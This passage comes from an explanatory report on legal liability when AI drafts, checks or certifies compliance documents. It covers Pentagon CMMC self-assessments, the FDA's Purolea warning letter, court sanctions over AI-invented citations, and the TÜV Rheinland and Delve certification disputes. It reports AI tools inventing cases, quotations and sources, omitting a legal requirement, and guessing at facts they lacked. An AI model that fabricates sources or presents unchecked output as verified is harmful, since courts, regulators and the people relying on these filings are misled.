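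Phase 2 was due to begin on 10 November 2026, but on 13 July the Pentagon (Department of War, 2026) suspended it and kept the self-assessments. Officials feared the cost would drive companies out of defence work, according to SC Media's *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements* (2026). In October, Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported that a task force had since outlined short- and medium-term changes.

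Phase 1 therefore remains in force in December 2026, and most contractors still assess themselves. According to the compliance vendor SecurityMetrics, the Pentagon can require an outside assessment for some high-priority programmes even in this phase. The MORSECORP case is an argument against the suspension, because the company's consultant needed less than three months to find what its own assessment had missed. But it is only one case, so it is weak evidence of how many other scores are wrong.

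Despite the suspension, a senior person at the contractor, called the affirming official, must still affirm in the Pentagon's database that the company complies. The Department of War (2025) reminded contractors to submit affirmations with their assessments, and TorchSec describes the affirmations as annual. ComplianceHub, a compliance website, warns that an inaccurate affirmation can lead to liability under the False Claims Act.

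The affirmation makes it easier to prove what a company knew because it names an official. After *Science Applications*, a relator has to find a person with guilty knowledge, and the named official is at least someone to question.

### When the system changes after the signature

When contractors affirm their scores only once a year, a score that was correct when affirmed can be wrong for most of a year before anyone has to check it again. Suppose a contractor correctly reports 110 in January. In March a technician turns off protection from malicious code on some servers to fix a slow program, and forgets to turn it back on. The true score is now 105. An AI tool that checks the servers every night would raise an alert the next morning.

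The alert is better evidence about the servers than an annual review, and it records when the tool notified the company. If staff restore the protection within two days, the log helps show good faith. If someone reads the alert and the company keeps sending invoices until June without fixing the problem, a relator could use the log much as the government used the consultant's warning of 27 July against MORSECORP.

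Two of the 110 controls require contractors to assess their security periodically and to monitor whether their controls still work. Each is worth five points, so a contractor that decided it was safer to do neither could not honestly report a score above 100.

Acting on a warning carries some legal risk too. When Georgia Tech's security staff reported the missing antivirus software in December 2021, Caravati suspended invoices on the contract, and the lab installed the software within days. The government later cited the suspension as evidence that the university knew its earlier invoices were false, and alleged that it had neither told the Pentagon nor returned the money already paid on those invoices.

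Contractors might prefer to share the monitoring record with the agency. Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, wants CMMC to focus less on assessments at a single point in time, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). If a tool sent officials the current score and every unresolved alert, a contractor could argue that the officials paid with full knowledge, which the agencies in *Aerojet* may have lacked. The Pentagon would get better information but might find it harder to sue a contractor whose failures it had watched for months.

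### Scoring documents instead of machines

Monitoring of this kind works only if the tool examines the machines. A language model can more easily examine documents, and the Georgia Tech allegations illustrate the problem with relying on those. Suppose the university had given its model plan to an AI and asked for a score. The AI might well have answered 98, which would have been correct for the lab described in the plan, but that lab did not exist. A more capable AI would not necessarily have done better, because the plan alone could not have shown whether any lab followed it.

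The government also alleged that the university let Astrolavos rely on the campus firewall instead of installing antivirus software on each machine. The lab's head of IT believed that the firewall scanned for viruses, but nobody had turned that feature on. An AI that read a description of this arrangement could have approved it without querying the firewall. The lab's security plan also left out nearly all its laptops and desktops, so a tool that tested every machine in the plan would have missed them.

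MORSECORP's consultant proposed 72 plans for closing the company's gaps. Thirteen involved technical work, 28 documentation, and 31 both. An AI could quickly draft the documents for the 28, which would be useful if the controls they described were working. The 31 mixed items are riskier because a tool that finds a finished policy might mark the item closed before the technical work is done. Before affirming the score, an official could ask for a scan of every device on the network to compare with the plan, and a test of whether the firewall blocks a harmless sample file.

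## Purolea's drug records and AI-written court filings: the duty to check a draft

Signing an AI-written document without reading it is usually careless rather than fraudulent, but it can still break laws that require the signer to check the document. In April 2026 the FDA applied one such law to Purolea Cosmetics Lab, a homeopathic drug maker in Livonia, Michigan. Judges have applied similar rules to far more documents, because people keep filing briefs that cite cases an AI invented.

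### The requirement the AI never mentioned

FDA investigators spent three days at Purolea's plant in October 2025. According to the FDA's later warning letter, *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), the owner had used AI agents to help the firm comply with FDA rules. The agents wrote drug specifications, procedures and master production records, which set out how to make each batch. The firm did not review these documents. It had also distributed drugs without process validation, meaning evidence that a manufacturing process reliably produces a drug that meets its specification. The owner told investigators she had not known the law required validation, because the AI agent never told her.

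The FDA treated the lack of review as a violation of 21 CFR 211.22(c), which does not mention AI. The regulation makes a drug maker's quality control unit responsible for "approving or rejecting all procedures or specifications" that affect a drug's identity, strength, quality or purity. If Purolea resumes production and uses AI for this work, the FDA requires an authorised person from that unit to review and clear any output or recommendation from an AI agent.

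A review by the same people might not have caught the missing validation. An omitted requirement leaves no wrong sentence to question, so the reviewer has to know the regulations or compare the draft with them. Kalie Richardson, a drug-law attorney whom Eglovitch (2026) interviewed for *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing*, thought nobody at the firm knew enough to tell when the AI was wrong. She did not think the FDA objected to AI drafting itself.

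Investigators also found insects and filth at the plant, and the firm released drugs without testing them for harmful microbes. It accepted suppliers' certificates without checking that the suppliers' tests were reliable, a mistake much like trusting the AI. It also sold unapproved drugs for shingles and genital herpes. Nichols (2026), in *What the Purolea Warning Letter Really Means for AI in Medtech*, argues that Purolea failed because it had no working quality system to receive the AI's drafts. Nichols works for a company that sells quality-management software, but the letter supports his reading. The FDA would probably have warned Purolea even if a person had written every document, so the case is weak evidence of how the agency would treat a well-run manufacturer whose reviewer missed one AI error.

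A warning letter also gives only the agency's view of the facts and the law, not a court's, and asks for a reply within 15 working days. Purolea had already stopped production, and no judge has ruled on the FDA's use of 211.22(c) against it. But the FDA's reading seems sound, because a quality unit can hardly approve a specification it has not read. The regulation also does not mention knowledge or intent, so the owner's ignorance was not a defense.

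### What a lawyer's signature certifies

Court filings have produced the largest body of rulings on signed documents that AI drafted. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who presents a document to a federal trial court certifies, among other things, that existing law, or a serious case for changing it, supports the document's legal arguments, and that evidence supports its factual claims or is likely to. The certification rests on the lawyer's knowledge and belief after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances".

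Judges use an objective standard to decide whether an inquiry was reasonable, asking what a competent lawyer would have checked. A sincere belief that the citations were real is therefore no defence. In *State National v. Dimon Treadwell* (2026), for example, a lawyer admitted to a "lack of diligence" because he had not checked that every quotation in his AI-assisted filing existed.

Bad faith depends on what the lawyer knew, suspected or intended. It matters most when a judge uses the court's inherent power to punish abuse of the judicial process. The Eleventh Circuit explained in *Parnell v. Florida Department of Corrections* (2026) that this power requires bad faith, but that a court can use it without direct proof of bad faith if a lawyer knowingly or recklessly raises a frivolous argument. That standard is close to reckless disregard under the False Claims Act. Sanctions for failure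 of inquiry require less, so a judge can sanction a lawyer for carelessness that the Act would not punish in a contractor.

### Mata v. Avianca

The first well-known case began when a passenger sued the airline Avianca, which argued that he had missed the deadline. His lawyer Steven Schwartz asked ChatGPT for cases in which an airline's bankruptcy had extended the deadline, and ChatGPT made some up. According to the ABA Journal's *Lawyers who 'doubled down' and defended ChatGPT's fake cases must pay $5K*, Schwartz put them in an affirmation, a formal statement to the court, for his colleague Peter LoDuca to sign. LoDuca, who had worked with Schwartz for more than 25 years and trusted him, did not look up the cases.

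In *Mata v. Avianca*, the airline told the court that it could not find the cases the plaintiff's lawyers had cited. The lawyers defended them and did not begin to admit the truth until 25 May 2023, after Judge Kevin Castel had ordered one of them to explain why he should not be sanctioned. Castel found bad faith based on "acts of conscious avoidance" and misleading statements to the court, and imposed a $5,000 penalty. Reed Smith's *Mata v. Avianca, Inc* reports that he saw nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool, but wrote that existing rules give lawyers a "gatekeeping role". The Louisiana Law Blog notes that he would have called sloppy research alone "objectively unreasonable", which falls short of bad faith.

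LoDuca was like an officer who signs whatever a trusted compliance department sends him. His trust was understandable at first, but once the airline reported that it could not find the cases, a few searches would have shown whether they existed.

### Lawyers who blamed the drafter

By 2026, lawyers had offered appeals courts many excuses for errors in AI-written filings. The Ninth Circuit's *LNU v. Blanche* (2026) concerned Mike Sethi and William Rounds, immigration lawyers whose firm had unlicensed law graduates write its legal arguments. The firm banned generative AI and required the graduates to check their own citations, but no licensed lawyer read the cases. Sethi filed an opening brief that cited two nonexistent cases, which the lawyers first called typing errors. At oral argument, Rounds told the judges that AI "was not used", then conceded that it might have been.

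The court suspended both men from practising before it for six months. It did not punish the use of AI, and the firm's ban on AI did not excuse them. An executive who relies on a similar ban when signing a safety filing is vouching for the policy rather than the document, and staff who break the policy are unlikely to report it.

In *Parnell*, a lawyer could not explain how two nonexistent opinions and at least five nonexistent quotations had got into his brief. The Eleventh Circuit suspected that he had used AI but did not have to prove it, because by signing the brief he vouched for its legal arguments, whether he, an assistant or a program had written them. The court ordered him to pay some of his opponent's legal fees and referred him to its conduct committee.

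On the same day in July 2026, another panel of that court published a much angrier rebuke. In *Akerlund v. Atlas Air, Inc* (Grant, 2026), Anthony Sabatini represented airline workers who objected to pandemic rules, and his opening brief relied on at least eight invented cases. After his opponents noticed, he tried to withdraw eight citations, but those were also fake and matched none of the invented cases in the brief. Grant wrote that Sabatini had violated his duties to his clients and the court by "outsourcing his legal work to an AI algorithm". The court imposed no fine or formal reprimand, but it referred him to the conduct committee too.

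Dishonesty after the error often increases the penalty. In *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, Elrod (2026) listed 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misstatements in a brief by Heather Hersh. Hersh blamed the errors on publicly available versions of the cases. The judges searched the free databases she named, did not find the quotations, and fined her $2,500. Elrod wrote that a more forthcoming response would probably have led to a lighter sanction. These rulings are therefore an imperfect guide to the penalty for a lawyer who fails to check a draft but admits it at once.

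Penalties also vary widely. A judge in Maine ordered a lawyer to take a course on AI and write checking procedures for her firm, according to Bloomberg Law's *Lawyer Who Misused AI Issued Non-Monetary Sanctions by Judge* (2026). Steptoe reports that a judge in Mississippi removed all four lawyers from a fee dispute after both sides filed invented citations. The UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* describes an appeals panel that only reminded a lawyer to "exercise care and diligence", over the dissent of a judge who wanted sanctions.

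### Florida's rule: certify the citation, not the tool

Courts could instead require lawyers to disclose their use of AI. In 2024, the Fifth Circuit considered requiring lawyers to certify either that they had not used generative AI or that a person had checked its output. It dropped the idea because existing rules required accuracy. Several local courts in Florida adopted disclosure requirements, but the state's highest court replaced them in June 2026.

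Under Florida's Rule 2.515(d)(2), anyone who signs a court filing represents that they have read it. The Supreme Court of Florida's *In re* (2026) amended the rule so that signers also represent that the legal authorities in the filing "exist and are accurately cited". The rule covers both lawyers and people without a lawyer, and it lets judges impose sanctions, including dismissing the case. Lower courts in Florida may no longer require filers to disclose AI use.

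In the Florida rule, the phrase "to the best of the signer's knowledge" applies to the claim that a filing has good grounds, but not to the claim that its authorities exist. A lawyer who checked carefully and was still fooled would therefore have made an inaccurate representation, although the judge could decide not to punish it. In that respect the rule is closer to the NRC's requirement of complete and accurate information than to Rule 11. It also avoids a weakness of disclosure rules, under which the judge learns how the lawyer produced a brief but not whether the brief is right.

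### Counting the cases

Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps a database of court decisions about AI-invented material. It held 2,334 cases on 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of the year, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. He attributes the fall largely to better AI models and tools. Before that, cases in the United States had risen steeply, from 37 in 2024 to 524 in 2025 (Langham, 2026).

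With some exceptions, Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* includes only decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, so it leaves out fakes that nobody notices. In *LNU*, the government's lawyers did not point out the two invented cases when they replied to Sethi's brief. The decline could therefore mean that AI makes fewer errors, or partly that the remaining errors are harder to see.

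In October 2026, the legal-data company Vaquill counted 885 American entries in the data for people representing themselves, more than the 587 involving lawyers. In Britain, the barrister Matthew Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) had reached 100 suspected or confirmed cases by then.

### Expert reports, victims' statements and a refund

The same failures occur in documents used as evidence. In a False Claims Act case against Intermountain Health Care, the defendants accused the relators' expert of citing fake sources. He then admitted using ChatGPT for research, and the relators withdrew his report, according to Hogan Lovells' *Avoid the “false claims” of AI hallucinations when litigating FCA matters*.

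In an English assault case, a police officer gave Microsoft's Copilot a transcript of interviews with a mother and asked for the "most tear-jerking" victim statement possible, according to Bot Mutiny's *Bureau Trawl Shared With Guardian Finds at Least 25 England and Wales* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report. The Court of Appeal said that no officer should ever prepare a witness statement this way. Checking the facts in the draft would not have solved the problem, because a court wants to know what the victim would have said.

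In 2025, Deloitte's Australian firm agreed to repay the last instalment of the roughly A$440,000 that a government department had paid it to review a computer system that penalises welfare recipients. Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, had noticed that the report cited works that did not exist. The report also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte corrected it and disclosed that it had used an OpenAI model.

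The department said the recommendations had not changed. That may be true, but a client pays a consultant partly for the evidence behind the recommendations. The refund settled a contract dispute, and nobody had to prove that Deloitte knew the references were false.

### What counts as a real check

Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, matches four kinds of legal error to the check that catches each. Safety filings can contain close equivalents:

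| Error | In a court filing | In a safety filing | What catches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented source | A case that does not exist | A test report that nobody wrote | Looking it up in an independent record |
| Misstated source | A real case that does not support the point | A real test of a different design | Reading the source |
| Outdated source | A case that a later court overturned | A standard that a newer one replaced | A current index of changes |
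| Weak reasoning | A needless concession | A hazard left out of the analysis | Someone who knows the system |

Only the first kind is easy to catch with a quick search. The Ninth Circuit warned that inaccuracies about real cases may be more dangerous than invented cases, because finding them often requires reading the source closely. They are also common. The UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues in which legal research tools hallucinated at rates of 17 to 33 per cent, even though they retrieve real documents before answering. Newer tools may hallucinate less.

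Experiments suggest that people often adopt an AI's mistakes. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave management consultants a business problem that GPT-4 tended to get wrong. About 84 per cent of those working without AI answered correctly, compared with 60 to 70 per cent of those using it. In a 2025 trial by Qazi and colleagues, doctors who had received AI training diagnosed written cases with advice from a chatbot. Doctors given advice with errors planted in half of it scored about 73 per cent on average, compared with 85 per cent for those given advice without planted errors.

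Neither experiment reproduced the situation of an engineer with the source documents and a week to read them, and both used models that are now old. Better models make fewer mistakes, but reviewers who rarely find mistakes may become less alert.

A reviewer's task also depends on what the tool does when it lacks a fact. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measured how often models guessed on questions they could not answer correctly. It reported rates of 50 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 4 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026, and 59 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in November. If a safety chapter needed ten facts that the model did not know, a model that guessed 59 per cent of the time would invent about six of them, and one that guessed 4 per cent of the time would most likely invent none. The test was a quiz, and a drafting tool that can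 search the project's files should need to guess less often. A low guessing rate does not protect against omissions such as Purolea's.

### Does full review cancel the gain?

Checking every line of an AI-written draft usually takes less time than writing the document would, although the main objection to these duties is that it takes just as long. Everstar's 208-page reactor draft would have taken a team four to six weeks to write. If it contained 400 checkable statements and each took ten minutes to trace to its source, one person could check them all in about 67 hours, or less than two working weeks, which would preserve much of the time saved.

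The objection is stronger when checking a statement means repeating the analysis behind it, as when an engineer checks a predicted peak temperature. For such documents, a signatory might reasonably spend most of the review time on claims that could lead to injury if wrong, and check a sample of the rest.

Checking a random sample is a good way to discover that a draft has many errors, but it can easily miss a few. Suppose the reviewer checks the 40 most important statements and a random 60 of the other 360. If 18 of those 360 are wrong, the sample has only about a 3 per cent chance of missing all of them. If only four are wrong, that chance rises to nearly half. Finding one error does not correct the others, so the reviewer then has to check the rest or send the draft back.

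Some rules don't allow sampling. The Ninth Circuit told lawyers to read everything they cite. In drug manufacturing, the eCFR's *§ 211.192 Production record review* requires the quality unit to review all production and control records before the firm releases a batch. According to Vaquill, the American Bar Association's more flexible guidance lets the amount of checking depend on the tool and the task. That makes sense for a memo summarising background reading, but a contractor who checks only a sample of the 110 security controls should say so in the attestation.

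Independent tools can do part of the checking. Free Law Project, the non-profit that publishes Hicks's guide, offers software that compares every citation in a brief with more than 18 million in its database and flags any it cannot find. This is a better check than asking the same chatbot whether its cases are real, because the database does not depend on the chatbot's output. A second AI model is less independent if it was trained on similar material or given the same incomplete files. As Hicks acknowledges, the citation software cannot determine whether a case supports the argument, so someone still has to read the case.

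It is much harder to prove afterwards that someone did read it. Bloomberg Law's *AI Slop Filings Show Lawyers Must Do More Than Check Citations* points out that a court can look up a case, but cannot easily tell whether the lawyer who signed a brief contributed any thought to it. A company could ask its reviewer to write down, for each important claim, which page of which source supports it and what the reviewer changed. That takes longer than a signature, and it is difficult to do without opening the source. (Another AI could fill in the notes, of course, so someone would have to spot-check those too.)

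## TÜV Rheinland and Delve: liability of outside certifiers

Outside certifiers are supposed to be free of the pressure that a company's own reviewers face from an employer that wants the document approved. When a certifier vouches for something false, the people harmed have often had no dealings with the certifier, so a court must first decide whether it owed them a duty of care.

### The implants that TÜV Rheinland certified

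Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, made silicone breast implants that hundreds of thousands of women received. EU law required PIP to hire a "notified body", a certifier approved by a member state. It hired TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company, which examined the design file and audited the quality system. The file named a medical-grade silicone gel, but PIP filled most of its implants with a cheaper industrial silicone. French inspectors discovered this in March 2010, and PIP soon went bankrupt. A French court later convicted its founder, Jean-Claude Mas, of fraud. PIP could not compensate the women, so many of them sued TÜV Rheinland.

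TÜV Rheinland visited PIP's factory eight times between November 1998 and March 2008, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union in *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017). TÜV Rheinland announced every visit and never looked at PIP's business records or had the implants examined. Mas told police that he had ordered his staff to hide the truth from the auditors.

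### What the EU court held in Schmitt

Elisabeth Schmitt received PIP implants in Germany in 2008 and had them removed in 2012. She claimed €40,000 from TÜV Rheinland, arguing that checking PIP's delivery notes and invoices would have shown that it was using the wrong silicone. Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked the EU court what the medical-devices directive required of a certifier. According to the law firm Bristows, the questions included whether a certifier must examine products and records routinely, or at least "where there is due cause".

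The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that certifiers had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or read the manufacturer's business records. But a certifier that has evidence that a device may not comply must take all necessary steps to meet its obligations.

The court also agreed with Schmitt that the certifier's role exists to protect the people who receive the device, but it left national law to decide when a certifier at fault must pay them. Brick Court Chambers notes two limits on national law. Under the principle of equivalence, a country may not treat these claims worse than similar domestic ones, and under the principle of effectiveness, it may not make them practically impossible to win. Palmer and Campbell (2017), in *Defective medical devices*, complained that the court "ultimately bats the question" of direct liability back to national judges.

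A certifier that never opens the records will see few warning signs, which weakens the duty to act on them. But a forensic search of every client would be expensive, and certifiers lack police powers. For medical devices, a recommendation to certifiers, which Lexaris reproduces, called for unannounced audits, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017) later made them compulsory at least once every five years. A surprise visit would have given PIP much less opportunity to hide its silicone.

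### Why French and German courts disagreed

The German court rejected Schmitt's claim in June 2017 because the lower courts had found nothing that should have alerted TÜV Rheinland. In February 2020, in a case brought by a public health insurer that had paid for removal operations, the same court held that the rules on notified bodies are partly there to protect patients, so a certifier that breaks them can be liable in tort. It sent the case back to the appeal court in Nuremberg to examine whether TÜV Rheinland had broken them.

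In France, a court in Toulon held TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013, and an appeal court in Aix-en-Provence cleared it in 2015. The country's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation, overturned the Aix ruling in October 2018. The Paris Court of Appeal then found the certifier negligent in May 2021, in a case brought by about 2,700 women. An important part of their argument was that PIP had bought too little of the approved gel for the number of implants it sold.

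National law explains part of the difference. The French Civil Code makes anyone who causes harm through fault liable for it. German tort law has no such general rule, so a claimant like Schmitt usually has to show an injury to a specific right or a breach of a law meant to protect her. Until 2020 it was unclear whether the rules on notified bodies counted as such a law.

The courts also saw the evidence differently, and since 2020 this difference has probably mattered more. They applied the same test from *Schmitt*, but the French judges thought a careful auditor would have noticed the problem. Comparing the material a factory buys with the goods it sells is a fairly basic check, so the French conclusion is persuasive, but it comes close to the general duty to read business records that the EU court had rejected.

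### What a SOC 2 report promises

TÜV Rheinland's client deceived it. The accusation against Delve, an American start-up that sells compliance software, is that its customers' auditors barely looked.

Many of those customers wanted a SOC 2 report, which companies often demand from a software supplier before trusting it with their data. In the report, an accountant gives an opinion on the supplier's security controls, following rules from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. A Type I report covers the design of the controls, and a Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period of months.

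The report combines attestations from two parties. The supplier describes its system and signs a statement that the description is accurate. The auditor lists the test it ran on each control, gives the result and signs an overall opinion. The independence rule bars the auditor from doing management's job and then judging the result. The auditor must itself design the tests, weigh the evidence and reach the conclusions. A compliance vendor can help the supplier write its description and gather its evidence, but it cannot also write the auditor's findings.

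### The 494 leaked reports

Two MIT dropouts, Karun Kaushik and Selin Kocalar, founded Delve in 2023. It reached a valuation of $300 million, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026). Its marketing promised AI agents that would make a company compliant in days. In March 2026 a customer using the pseudonym DeepDelver published *Delve* (2026), which accused the company of fabricating evidence and writing auditors' conclusions for them.

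The accusation draws on a spreadsheet that Delve had accidentally left public, which linked to customers' reports. DeepDelver analysed 575 files, of which 494 were SOC 2 reports, and 493 of those reports contained the same sentence about endpoint security. This overlap proves little by itself, because the sentence comes from the supplier's description, where templates are allowed, and small software companies often have similar systems.

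The auditors' sections are harder to explain. Some drafts already contained the auditor's tests, results and overall opinion before the customer had described its system. All 259 Type II reports recorded that the auditor could not test certain controls because the customer had not suffered a security incident, made a significant change to key staff, or lost a client. If 95 per cent of small companies go three months without losing a client, the chance that 259 unconnected companies would all do so is about two in a million. At 99 per cent, the chance is about 7 per cent. All 259 reports also listed cybersecurity insurance as a control, but the conclusion that followed was about security incidents and did not show whether the company had any insurance.

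The accusations call for caution because the accuser is anonymous and was an unhappy customer. Some of the 494 files were test files (one gave the company's name as "g"), and at least one company appears more than once, so the files cover fewer than 494 real companies. The files were also drafts, so an auditor could have done real tests later and replaced the text. DeepDelver responds that the published reports match the drafts. In the example given, the report for a company called Ziina, the only change was a digital signature.

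DeepDelver also maintains that the product was "practically devoid of any real AI". On this account, customers mostly accepted forms that Delve had already filled in, including minutes of board meetings that never took place. Only 14 of more than 100 advertised integrations collected any data, and the rest just let customers upload screenshots. One of the few AI features was a chatbot that responded more than half the time that the customer's evidence was insufficient. If that is right, the alleged fraud needed only templates and a script to fill in names, and the AI was the part of the product most likely to flag insufficient evidence.

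### Delve's denial and the first lawsuit

Delve denies the accusation and, according to Infinity Compliance, has stated that it is not an auditor and never signed an audit report. After the leak, Kaushik assured customers by email that their reports were valid. On 3 April 2026 the founders blamed "a targeted cyberattack from a malicious actor, not a whistleblower", The Tech reported. The following day Kaushik apologised for operational gaps during fast growth and offered every customer a free new audit from a new network of auditors. Y Combinator, the start-up accelerator that had backed Delve, cut ties with the company.

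Observatorio Global UDLAP's *Embattled startup Delve has ‘parted ways’ with Y Combinator*, a summary of a TechCrunch article, reports that Delve had dropped audit firms it considered substandard and described its templates as starting points. Replacing the auditors makes it harder for Delve to argue that the earlier audits were beyond criticism, though it is not an admission. DeepDelver identifies Accorp as the firm behind most of the leaked reports and alleges that it operates from India with no real presence in the United States.

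Development Corporate, a consultancy's blog, quotes an alleged recording in which Kaushik asks a colleague whether Accorp looks at Delve's platform "at all" and says that the auditors "take all the liability". The blog treats the recording as evidence that he knew. Nobody appears to have authenticated it, and his question suggests doubt more than knowledge. Doubt would still matter in a fraud case, as possible evidence of deliberate ignorance.

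The first known lawsuit to name Delve was brought by Heidi White and Kristen Beltran, who had no connection to the company. They are suing in a federal court in Texas over a data breach at Mercor, a recruiting company that supplies experts to AI developers. ComplianceHub traces the breach to LiteLLM, a popular software library maintained by BerriAI, which obtained its security certifications with Delve's help. In March 2026 hackers stole BerriAI's publishing credentials and released two infected versions of the library, which were available for about 40 minutes. Mercor was among the thousands of companies affected. The complaint adopts DeepDelver's accusations and alleges that BerriAI displayed its certificates to reassure users such as Mercor. When ComplianceHub described the case in April, no court had found any defendant liable.

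The plaintiffs will have trouble with causation. They need to show that a proper audit would have exposed the weakness the hackers used, and that BerriAI would then have fixed it or Mercor would have avoided the library. Developers download LiteLLM millions of times a day, and many have probably never looked at its certificates. BerriAI switched to another compliance vendor after the breach, and in their complaint the plaintiffs treat this as an implicit acknowledgment that Delve's certifications were inadequate. But a company in BerriAI's position would have good reason to switch whether or not the accusations were true.

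Regulators could act without proving that anyone lost money. State accountancy boards license the firms that sign SOC 2 reports and can discipline them, and the Federal Trade Commission can pursue a vendor for deceptive marketing. DeepDelver also appealed to the Securities and Exchange Commission, because one of the leaked reports concerned a subsidiary of Duos Technologies, a listed company. According to DeepDelver, the subsidiary claimed that the audit covered privacy and three other subjects when the auditor had tested only security.

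### Who could be liable to whom

Suppose the accusations are true, and a hospital gives patient data to a software supplier after reading its SOC 2 report. Hackers then steal the data through a security flaw that a real audit would have found.

The hospital's simplest claim is against the supplier, because their contract probably contains a promise about security, and a company can break a contract without knowing it. The supplier also signed its own statement about its controls, so it cannot attribute the report entirely to the auditor. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns companies that relied on flawed certificates that they may be liable. The hospital's own patients and regulators may also ask why it accepted the report without questions.

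The supplier could try to pass the loss on to Delve and the auditor. A supplier that honestly believed an auditor had tested its controls has a good claim. It would have much more difficulty if it had accepted minutes of a board meeting that it knew never happened, because courts are reluctant to help a claimant recover for a deception it took part in. DeepDelver admits that the writer's own company adopted policies it knew to be inaccurate, and kept quiet when an AI tool repeated the false statements to a potential customer. Good faith may therefore be less common among Delve's customers than the word "victim" suggests. (If such a customer used its report to win federal money, the False Claims Act could apply to it.)

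The hospital could also sue the auditor, with which it has no contract. American courts have been wary of such claims since *Ultramares v. Touche*, a 1931 New York case. An accounting firm had certified the balance sheet of a rubber importer that was in fact insolvent, and a lender relied on it. Judge Benjamin Cardozo refused to hold the accountants liable to the lender for negligence, because one careless mistake could then expose them to claims from an unlimited number of strangers. Many states now allow negligence claims from a limited group that the accountant knew would receive the report. A hospital that obtained the SOC 2 report as a prospective customer may well belong to that group, since such reports usually name prospective customers among their intended users. Patients and people who saw only a badge on the supplier's website probably do not.

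Courts tend to be more generous to plaintiffs when a false certificate leads to physical injury than when it causes only financial loss. In *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), a California appeals court allowed a shopper who had slipped in new shoes to sue Hearst, whose magazine *Good Housekeeping* had given the shoes its seal. The women with PIP implants therefore had an advantage over a company that loses money because of a bad security report.

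If Delve supplied only templates and software, it can argue that the auditor was responsible for the audit, and the hospital would have to rely on the kind of tool maker's liability at issue in the eClinicalWorks case. If Delve wrote the auditor's findings, somebody else's signature on them is a weak defence against a fraud claim. Even if someone did say that the auditors "take all the liability", that would not help Delve, because an agreement between Delve and an auditor cannot take away the hospital's claims.

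### A certifier deceived, and a certifier that never tested

TÜV Rheinland was wrong about PIP's implants, but it had visited the factory and examined the file, so its liability depends on whether it was careful enough. Courts in two countries have disagreed about that for years. By contrast, an auditor that signs a list of tests nobody performed has made a false statement about its own work. The statement is false even if the client hid nothing, and the auditor can know that without suspecting the client.

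Cardozo drew this distinction in *Ultramares*. He rejected the negligence claim but sent the fraud claim to a new trial, because accountants who certify something as true to their own knowledge, when they have no such knowledge, cannot escape liability by saying they believed it. Fraud claims are also open to some people who may be unable to sue for negligence, so it would matter less whether the hospital belonged to a limited group. Winning may bring in less money, however, because professional insurance usually excludes deliberate fraud. TÜV Rheinland was large enough to pay a judgment, but one against a small audit firm with no American assets could be almost worthless.

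The audit of one Delve customer, the software company Lovable, falls between the two cases. DeepDelver thinks that the auditor, Prescient, wrote its own tests and conclusions, but that Delve had supplied a templated description and fake board minutes. If so, Prescient resembles TÜV Rheinland. Its liability would depend partly on whether it had seen the same minutes from other Delve customers, since identical minutes from unrelated companies are a clear warning sign.

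### When one AI prepares the evidence and writes the opinion

DeepDelver's account is mostly about templates, but a capable AI could do the same two jobs properly, or appear to. It could collect a supplier's evidence, draft the description, test each control and write the auditor's opinion. Each report would be worded differently, so a search for repeated sentences would find nothing.

A vendor that sells software to suppliers loses customers if they fail their audits, so it has a financial reason to make its auditing software lenient. Separate ownership deals with that problem, but two separate companies could still miss the same mistakes if both use the same underlying model. Suppose the AI wrongly accepts the evidence for ten of 110 controls. An auditor who inspects the machines might catch eight of the mistakes, while the same model, given the same files, might catch one.

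An auditor can use AI and remain independent, for example by writing its own instructions for the AI, taking evidence directly from the supplier's systems and having a person examine a sample of the controls that passed. The chatbot's repeated messages to Delve's customer that the evidence was insufficient suggest that an AI need not be lenient. But in the process DeepDelver describes, the customer and the auditor could both ignore those messages.

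AI may also expose certifiers to more negligence claims. Suppose each implant needs 300 grams of gel, and a factory buys three tonnes of approved gel, enough for 10,000 implants, but sells 30,000. Software that reads the invoices could flag the mismatch in seconds. The certifier would then hold the kind of evidence that triggered the duty in *Schmitt*, and leaving the flag unread would be risky. An unread log is weak proof of knowledge under the False Claims Act, but a negligence court asks what a careful certifier would have noticed. If such checks become cheap and common, a certifier that skips them may also look careless.

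### Notified bodies under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires notified bodies mainly for two groups of high-risk AI systems. One is biometric systems, such as facial recognition, where the provider has not fully applied official standards or none exist. The other is AI in products that already need an outside certifier, including many medical devices. For most of the high-risk systems that the Act lists by use, such as tools that screen job applicants, the provider does its own assessment.

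A notified body must be independent of the provider and of its competitors. It may not help design, develop or sell the kind of system it assesses, and it may not do consultancy work that threatens its independence. Under these rules, one company could not lawfully do both Delve's work and the auditor's. The Act does not ban notified bodies from using AI. They are fully responsible for work they subcontract, so it would be odd if they could disclaim responsibility for the output of their own software.

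Notified bodies must also carry liability insurance unless the state accepts the liability. A provider that gives a notified body incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to a request can be fined up to €7.5 million or 1 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A notified body that breaks its own duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent. For small companies, the lower figure applies in each case.

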